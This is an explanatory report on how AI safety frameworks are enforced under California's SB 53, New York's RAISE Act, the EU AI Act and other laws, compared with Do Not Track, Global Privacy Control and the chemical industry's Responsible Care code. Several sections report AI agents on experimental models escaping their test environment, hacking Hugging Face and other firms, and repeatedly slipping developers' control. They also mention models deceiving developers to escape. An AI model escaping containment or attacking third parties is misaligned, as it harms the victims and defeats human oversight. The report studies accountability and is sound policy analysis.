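AI companies wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary policies, but a company that breaks its own framework may now be breaking the law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union can fine developers that neglect severe risks, and investors can sue over a misleading share-offering document.

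| Law | What it requires | Who can act | Largest penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report the gravest incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | One public allegation, no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
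| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Questions to two companies, with formal investigations expected |
| California's unfair competition law | Do business lawfully, fairly and honestly | State attorney general; private parties who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation (state suits only), plus court orders | Two lawsuits in November 2026 |
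| US securities law | Describe the company accurately to investors | Investors and the federal regulator | Depends on investors' losses | No known case about a safety framework |

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights and how they manage the risks of using their models internally.

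The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in. A company can therefore satisfy this part of the law by promising very little in its framework and keeping those promises. If it breaks them, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

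A company can also change its framework. Suppose the framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model without a particular safeguard, and on 1 March the company finds that its new model is one of these. If it releases the model the next day without the safeguard, it breaks the law. If it deletes the rule first, it appears to have until 31 March to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might learn of the change four weeks after the release. This option is limited because the company must publish a report when it releases the model, summarising what it did to fulfil its framework, and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

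California has few ways to check whether companies comply with SB 53. A company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

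SB 53 protects some of the staff who might provide those tips. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

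But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and is little help if the conduct is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also does not protect employees who take their concerns to a reporter, as Mills's sources did.

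### The first cases in California

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods.

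The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

A much more serious incident followed in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

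The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to report it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

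In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of his complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

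The older laws give the state some advantages. SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates. The penalties could also be larger, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation and courts sometimes count each person misled as a separate violation. If a court did this for a million of OpenAI's users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to award less.

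Getting information from OpenAI has been harder. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, in late September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Outside researchers, who have no legal power to demand evidence, have made much the same complaint. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a similar demand by a coalition of 15 states.

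Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, used the same unfair competition law that month to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be difficult for groups that mainly fear a future catastrophe.

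California is also adding to SB 53. In September, Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems, and another that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Such standards could remove SB 53's main weakness, which is that each company decides what it has to do.

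### New York and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot yet enforce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's.

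The federal government could still override these laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the government has said it wants a national law that would override the states' rules. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

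Congress had not settled these questions by November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with them. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were starting to adopt another voluntary arrangement, a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. He also noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

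### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. It applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

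The EU's code of practice, whose copyright chapter covers robots.txt, also has a safety chapter that describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They must consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

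Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. Mistral's signature could matter more than its Seoul pledge seems to have, because a European regulator can now ask Mistral for its safety framework.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the code of practice, but a company that signed the code and then ignored its own framework would lose its easiest way of showing that it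 had complied with the Act.

The Commission may soon use these powers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions. Formal investigations could open that month, it said, over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

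Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. If this exclusion applies, OpenAI's duties under the Act had not yet begun.

The text also supports the opposite view, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions" and the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI could answer that this phrase means planned trials, and that nobody planned for the agents to leave their test environment. A better argument for the Commission is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks that come from "development" as well as from sale and use. That requirement would mean little if everything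 before release were exempt. If the companies still win the argument, European law will have the same gap as SB 53, which did not require a report of an attack by models still in testing.

### Investors, customers, insurers and staff

Anthropic described its acceleration threshold in its S-1, the filing for its planned share sale, and so exposed itself to a liability that its safety policy alone does not create. If an S-1 contains a false or misleading statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. The legal protection that American companies usually have for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

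This may have affected how soon Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. But the company did not attribute the announcement to legal risk, and METR's findings alone may have prompted it.

However, securities law encourages companies to make accurate statements, not to develop AI with restraint. A company that warns investors it may abandon its safety framework is less exposed to their lawsuits than one that promises to keep it. Investors also need a loss to sue over, so they would have no claim if a company broke its framework and its share price rose.

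Customers could put the promises in an AI company's safety framework into their contracts and cancel if the company broke them. But a customer who gets a better model sooner has little reason to object to an early release, particularly if the danger falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. There is no well-documented case of a large customer leaving an AI company for breaking its framework.

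Insurers have a stronger financial interest, since they would have to pay for the damage. So far some have responded by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the insured company with its own losses, which may make it more careful, but the insurer has no reason to check whether anyone follows a safety framework. A policy that required the company to follow its framework would give the insurer a reason to check.

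Staff and outside evaluators can't fine anyone, but they can inform people who have more power, as METR's study did for Anthropic's investors. According to Johnson, testing organisations including METR have also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to give METR or any other evaluator access.

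### The suit over slowing down

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Two months later, the nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta, in effect for developing AI too fast.

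American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint pause could violate this law because customers would wait longer for better products. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The subscribers still have to show that there was an agreement. Courts don't usually infer one just because several executives publicly supported the same idea, so the suit may well fail.

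Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage AI developers from cooperating. Anthropic's promise to follow its own industry recommendations depends on its confidence that other developers are following them too. The obvious way to gain that confidence is to ask them, but an antitrust lawyer would warn against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

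A company can avoid much of the risk by acting alone. It can publish what it will do, read what its rivals publish and decide for itself whether they have done enough. This is slower than an agreement, and it works badly when the crucial evidence is confidential, as most of METR's evidence about Anthropic was. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would solve the problem more fully, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

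### Whether companies promise less

Making promises enforceable could also make companies promise less. A company that risks a fine or a lawsuit for breaking its framework can reduce that risk by following the framework more carefully or by writing one that is easier to follow. SB 53 allows both. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

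Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one that could go further than the law. A company that does this can make ambitious promises in one document while trying to limit its legal duties to what the other contains. The separation isn't complete, since SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

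The timing of Anthropic's largest rewrite also fits the theory. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its commitment to pause. But it gave the collective action problem as its reason, and the fine for breaking the commitment would have been trivial compared with the cost of a pause. OpenAI added the exception about its rivals' behaviour in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Competition explains these changes at least as well as fear of penalties does.

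OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the theory. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require monitoring for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI was also rewriting its own framework because of its agents' escapes.

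A stricter law, however, would bind OpenAI's competitors as well, unlike a stricter promise, so OpenAI would not fall behind by obeying it. Asking for such a law is consistent with wanting more safety but being unwilling to adopt stricter rules alone.

SB 53 also raises the minimum, since Seoul signatories that never published a framework must now have one if they meet the law's size thresholds. The law could thus lead the most careful companies to promise less and the least careful to promise more. Repeating METR's 2025 comparison of frameworks would help test this. It would support the theory if companies subject to SB 53 had dropped their conditions for halting development while companies outside the law had kept theirs.

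Weaker promises could eventually lead to weaker laws. CSIS finds that the most demanding state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have passed. If legislators keep copying industry practice, a company that removes a commitment from its framework also makes future laws less likely to require that commitment.

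## What happened to other voluntary signals and industry codes

Most features of robots.txt barely changed in thirty years, so its history alone can't show which of them matter, but other voluntary arrangements had different features. Do Not Track, a browser setting, dealt with tracking by advertisers, which people could hardly detect. Global Privacy Control is almost the same signal, but California law backs it. Responsible Care, a chemical industry code, covers how companies run their own plants, so it is closer to an AI safety framework than either signal is.

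### Do Not Track

When someone turned on Do Not Track, their browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent. This signaled to the website, and to the advertising companies whose code ran on it, that the user did not want to be tracked from site to site, but like robots.txt, it did not block anyone who ignored it.

A robots.txt rule names a path, so a crawler's operator can tell exactly which pages to avoid. "Do not track" is much vaguer. A company could read it as a request to stop collecting data about the person, or only to stop using the data to choose advertisements. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, formed a group to work on the signal, according to the technology news site LWN. The group defined compliance in *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, but the document did not reach the stage at which companies try out a proposed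 standard until April 2016.

By then the advertising industry had found a reason to ignore many Do Not Track requests. In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would turn on Do Not Track by default. Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, called this a step towards "privacy by default" (IAPP, 2012). Stu Ingis, a lawyer for the Digital Advertising Alliance, doubted that anyone would follow the command "when it's not really a consumer choice".

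The Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* says that the alliance's member associations represented more than 5,000 companies. Its voluntary programme honoured the Do Not Track signal if a person had chosen to send it. In October 2012 the alliance announced that companies did not have to honour a signal that a browser sent automatically. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* adds that the bodies enforcing the programme would not penalise companies for ignoring these automatic signals.

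The advertisers had a point, since a signal that a browser sends by default reveals little about what any one person wants. But the signal looked the same whether an Internet Explorer user had chosen it or left the default alone, so a company that ignored the default also ignored people who objected to tracking. The default also made compliance much more expensive, because it extended the request from the few people who change their settings to most users of a major browser.

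The law did little to discourage companies from ignoring Do Not Track. California required websites to say whether they complied with the signal, but not to comply, as Hausladen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025). Users could do little themselves, because they could rarely see which companies were tracking them, let alone block those companies.

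W3C closed its Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019, explaining in a notice from Jia (2019) that "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, according to Engadget's *Firefox will no longer support "do not track" feature*. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in version 135, released in February 2025. Mozilla said that many sites did not respect the signal and that it could even reduce privacy, as quoted in HotHardware's *Firefox's Do Not Track Privacy Toggle Is Gone*. Sites can use an unusual setting such as Do Not Track to help recognise a particular browser.

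### Global Privacy Control

Firefox users now have Global Privacy Control (GPC) instead. It works the same way, by adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to the browser's requests, but its scope is narrower. Users refuse to let a business sell their personal information or share it for advertising based on their activity across different sites. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, defines both selling and sharing and gives California residents the right to refuse them.

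California's attorney general confirmed in 2021 that Global Privacy Control (GPC) counts as a valid refusal, according to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025). Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business must follow the signal from a person's browser even if that person's settings on its site allow it to sell their data. The business may tell the person about the conflict.

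The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* recounts. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has since brought its own cases. In November 2026 it announced a $910,986 settlement with the vehicle maker Polaris over ignored browser signals and other failures. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, reports that the regulator had observed the "Decline All" button on Polaris's site triggering a Meta tracking pixel, an invisible image that reports a visit.

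The same month, the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that included failing to process the signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must also test its opt-out systems every quarter. The clothing company Filson paid only $217,987 because it showed that it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine. But it also had to stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it could certify that it complied. Halting sales deters companies more than a small fine does, since they can't treat it as a cost of continuing to sell the data.

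California's Opt Me Out Act, passed in 2025, will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal from January 2027. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a public comment period on new rules for these signals.

### How many websites obey the signal

A website that receives a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal has to pass the refusal on to the advertising companies it works with. Many sites do this with a consent string, a short code that advertisers' software can read. In the older format, "1YYN" means the site told the person about their right to refuse (the first Y) and the person refused (the second Y). Researchers can visit a site with GPC switched on and check whether the string changes.

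| Date | Sites the researchers counted | Share recording the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of four privacy codes | 44% |
| April 2024 | The same kind of site | 45% |
| April 2024 | Sites using the newer consent string | 15% |
| August 2025 | Sites using the older consent string | 47% |
| August 2025 | Sites using the newer consent string | 47% |

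The first two rows come from Hausladen and colleagues, who examined 11,708 sites and counted a site as compliant only if every code on it recorded the refusal. Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used any of the codes. The April result therefore shows that about 15% of all such sites complied. Most of the others had no codes, so the researchers could not check whether they complied.

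The last two rows come from *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), for which Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 leading sites from internet addresses in California. They also cite the earlier research's 15% figure for the newer string. The increase from 15% to 47% in sixteen months is encouraging, but the samples differ, and Aziz and Wilson counted a site if any one relevant section of the string fully recorded the refusal.

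Advertisers can also keep tracking a user after a site records the user's refusal. Aziz and Wilson compared what each site loaded before and after they opted out, using Global Privacy Control and two other methods. Depending on the method, 5% to 7% of the sites that had used tracking pixels stopped loading them, while 29% to 38% loaded at least as many as before. In the visits without an opt-out, 83% of the advertising companies never received a consent string, which encodes the user's choices, so they probably would not have learned of a refusal that way.

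Some of this tracking may be legal, because California lets a business send data to a contractor that agrees not to use it for its own purposes, and Aziz and Wilson could not see these private contracts. The firm webXray went further in its own audit, alleging "industrial-scale noncompliance", according to PYMNTS. But webXray sells its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding them.

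### How much difference the law made

GPC has clearly done better than Do Not Track, which the advertising industry largely ignored and browsers have dropped. It is hard to say how much better, because there is no similar measurement of compliance with Do Not Track. Legal force was not enough by itself. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study from August 2022, a year after the attorney general's confirmation, in which only 12% of sites respected GPC. The later rate of about 45% comes from a differently chosen set of sites, so it doesn't show that compliance almost quadrupled.

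Other research the paper cites found that more sites respected the signal in November 2023 than a year earlier. The Sephora case may have contributed, but businesses also had a new legal incentive to comply. From January 2023, a business that respected automatic signals no longer had to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on its home page.

The two signals also differed in ways unrelated to penalties. Firefox users have to turn GPC on themselves, except in private browsing, according to IAPP's *Mozilla to embed Global Privacy Control in Firefox settings* (2023). This weakens the objection advertisers made to Microsoft's default. Many websites already used consent software that can process GPC automatically. The most popular product, OneTrust, was on 18% of the sites Aziz and Wilson examined.

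The most important difference between GPC and Do Not Track may be that GPC came with a definition of what companies had to do, while Do Not Track's was still unfinished when advertisers decided how to respond. California's privacy law provided both the definition and the fines, so their effects can't be separated. In the earlier model of repeated visits, a fine makes disobedience more expensive even when the person sending the signal can't retaliate. But around half of companies still don't comply, evidently because they think the risk is worth taking or haven't set up their software properly.

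### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, required every member to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each could decide by how much, just as AI companies choose their own capability thresholds. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members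 described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants had to send to the federal government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions.

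Members did not improve their scores any faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but this result is less certain because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160, so there was little data to use. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so looking at members alone would have made the code seem successful.

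King and Lenox suggest that the code suffered from adverse selection, in which an arrangement attracts the least desirable participants because outsiders can't tell them apart from the rest. A heavily polluting company gains more than a clean one from membership that makes both look responsible. Consistent with this explanation, members in 1990 polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same branches of the industry.

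But the trade association already had members when it adopted the code, and those companies had not joined to get the badge. Later changes in membership are a better test, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies joined or cleaner ones left. Their results fit another explanation, moral hazard, at least as well. A company that already has the badge faces less outside pressure and may make less effort.

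Later research supports the finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Emissions in their sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress.

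In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers estimated that the code did prevent accidents, about three a year for every 100 plants, or 0.7 using a different statistical method. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so companies had more reason of their own to follow the parts of the code that prevented accidents than the parts that reduced emissions.

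The code may also have protected companies' reputations without making them cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the code began. Limiting that harm was one of the industry's aims, but it also left companies with less to lose from a competitor's poor safety record.

### What outside certification added

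Starting in 2005, the trade association required certification by outside auditors. Self-assessment had been an obvious weakness of the code, so the new requirement was a good test of whether independent checks could fix it.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after third-party certification was introduced. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no statistically detectable average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 plants. Certification may still have had average effects that were too small or too variable for these studies to detect.

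What the auditors checked may explain this. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado describe a standard that requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but doesn't set a level of emissions. An auditor could honestly certify a company with a well-run system and modest goals. An outside review of an AI company's safety framework could have the same weakness if the reviewer checked only that the company had followed its own procedures.

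### A nuclear industry code with a regulator behind it

The American nuclear power industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supported the institute, and Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessments of members. The commission could then carry out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

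It also helped that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a rival that spent less. A trade association can't easily create these conditions. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, which may make it hard for AI companies to enforce a joint pause.

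King has since argued that effective industry codes tend to have impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The nuclear institute fits this description. Do Not Track had neither a credible threat nor regular checks. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that checks accomplish little if they don't measure the harm.

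Checking compliance also requires a clear definition of what a company must achieve. California's regulator can test a website by sending it a GPC signal because the law specifies how the site must respond. Responsible Care defined many practices, but no level of pollution that would count as failure. King and Lenox could still measure its results because federal law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the code. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

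## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An AI developer deciding whether to keep a safety promise weighs much the same things as a crawler operator deciding whether to obey robots.txt. Breaking the promise brings a gain now and risks a loss later. The earlier model of repeated visits therefore fits the developer too, with new meanings for its terms:

- B is what the developer gains each month from the trust of its staff, customers, investors and governments.
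- g is its gain from breaking the promise once, for instance by releasing a model before the safeguards are ready.
- p is the chance that outsiders find out. For simplicity, the developer then loses all of that trust.
- d is still the weight it gives to the future.

The developer's decision also depends on h, the loss the developer should expect from an accident it might cause. Another factor is k, the share of trust it loses if it openly rewrites the promise instead of breaking it.

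A developer that breaks its promise secretly should expect to lose p·d·B/(1 − d) in future trust. One that rewrites the promise loses k·d·B/(1 − d), because everyone can see the change. A self-interested company picks whichever costs less, so it keeps the promise only if

g ≤ h + m·d·B/(1 − d)

where m is the smaller of p and k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10, d is 0.9, h is 5, p is 0.5 and k is 0.1. All the future trust is then worth 90, and the developer keeps its promise if it would gain at most 14 by breaking it. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 0.9, the limit is still 14, because the developer would still lose less by rewriting the promise than by risking detection. If rewriting lost the developer half of the trust instead of a tenth, the limit would rise to 50.

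| Feature | robots.txt | Safety framework | Effect on the safety promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The site owner | The company that must obey | Less durable (low k) |
| Visibility | Requests appear in the site's logs | A skipped test may leave no trace outside | Less durable (lower p) |
| Precision | A match between two paths | A judgement about danger | Less durable (lower p) |
| Cost | A page | Weeks or months of a flagship model | Less durable (higher g) |
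| Retaliation | The owner can block or sue | The people at risk can't withdraw | Less durable, though the company has more trust to lose |
| Actors | Thousands of operators | A handful of companies | More durable while they stay few (higher p) |
| Self-interest | The operator bears little of the harm | The company and its staff share the danger | More durable (higher h) |

The rows don't count equally, so adding them up would prove nothing.

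### Who writes the rule

Publishers write robots.txt rules to restrain other companies, whereas an AI company writes its safety framework to restrain itself. When pages became valuable to AI companies, publishers asked for more restraint, and the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler more than doubled in twenty months. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, loosened their own commitments as they had more to lose by holding back.

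The two arrangements therefore fail differently. When crawlers stop obeying robots.txt, disallowed requests accumulate in server logs, whereas a company can comply fully with its safety framework even as the framework becomes much weaker.

The difference isn't absolute, because a crawler's operator can also rewrite its own policy on which programs obey robots.txt, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT-User. Writing your own rule also has the advantage that you can fix it if it turns out to be bad. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, defends it partly for this reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he worries that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights led the company to neglect duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

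It is hard to measure how much trust a company loses by rewriting its commitments, but the commercial loss looks small. GovAI notes that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments after the rewrite. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that seven months later the company was preparing to sell shares and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Its business might have done even better without the rewrite, but its customers and investors evidently did not leave.

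### What outsiders can see and prove

A website's owner can study crawlers without their operators' help. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used their own institution's server logs to analyse 130 bots that identified themselves. But nobody outside an AI company has a similar log of the safety tests it runs or skips.

Even a test the company does run can mislead. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that a model may seem to lack a dangerous ability and then show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Testers therefore have to try hard to get the model's best performance. When a test finds nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough.

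The rule in a safety commitment is also much less exact than a line in robots.txt, which a crawler applies by comparing two strings of characters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a threshold that a model reaches when it can "meaningfully assist novices" in creating and deploying weapons of mass destruction, and somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful.

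Karnofsky's 2024 paper describes an experiment that would settle whether an AI model can help novices produce and release a particular weapon. Researchers would give people with no relevant expertise the model and some basic equipment, and tell them to try. A control group would try without the model. Since nobody can responsibly run this experiment, companies use substitutes. Some ask volunteers to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is probably safe in this respect, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

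Anthropic has had this problem since May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Karnofsky writes that nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. A company in that zone can defend almost any decision, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken its promise, even with full access to the evidence.

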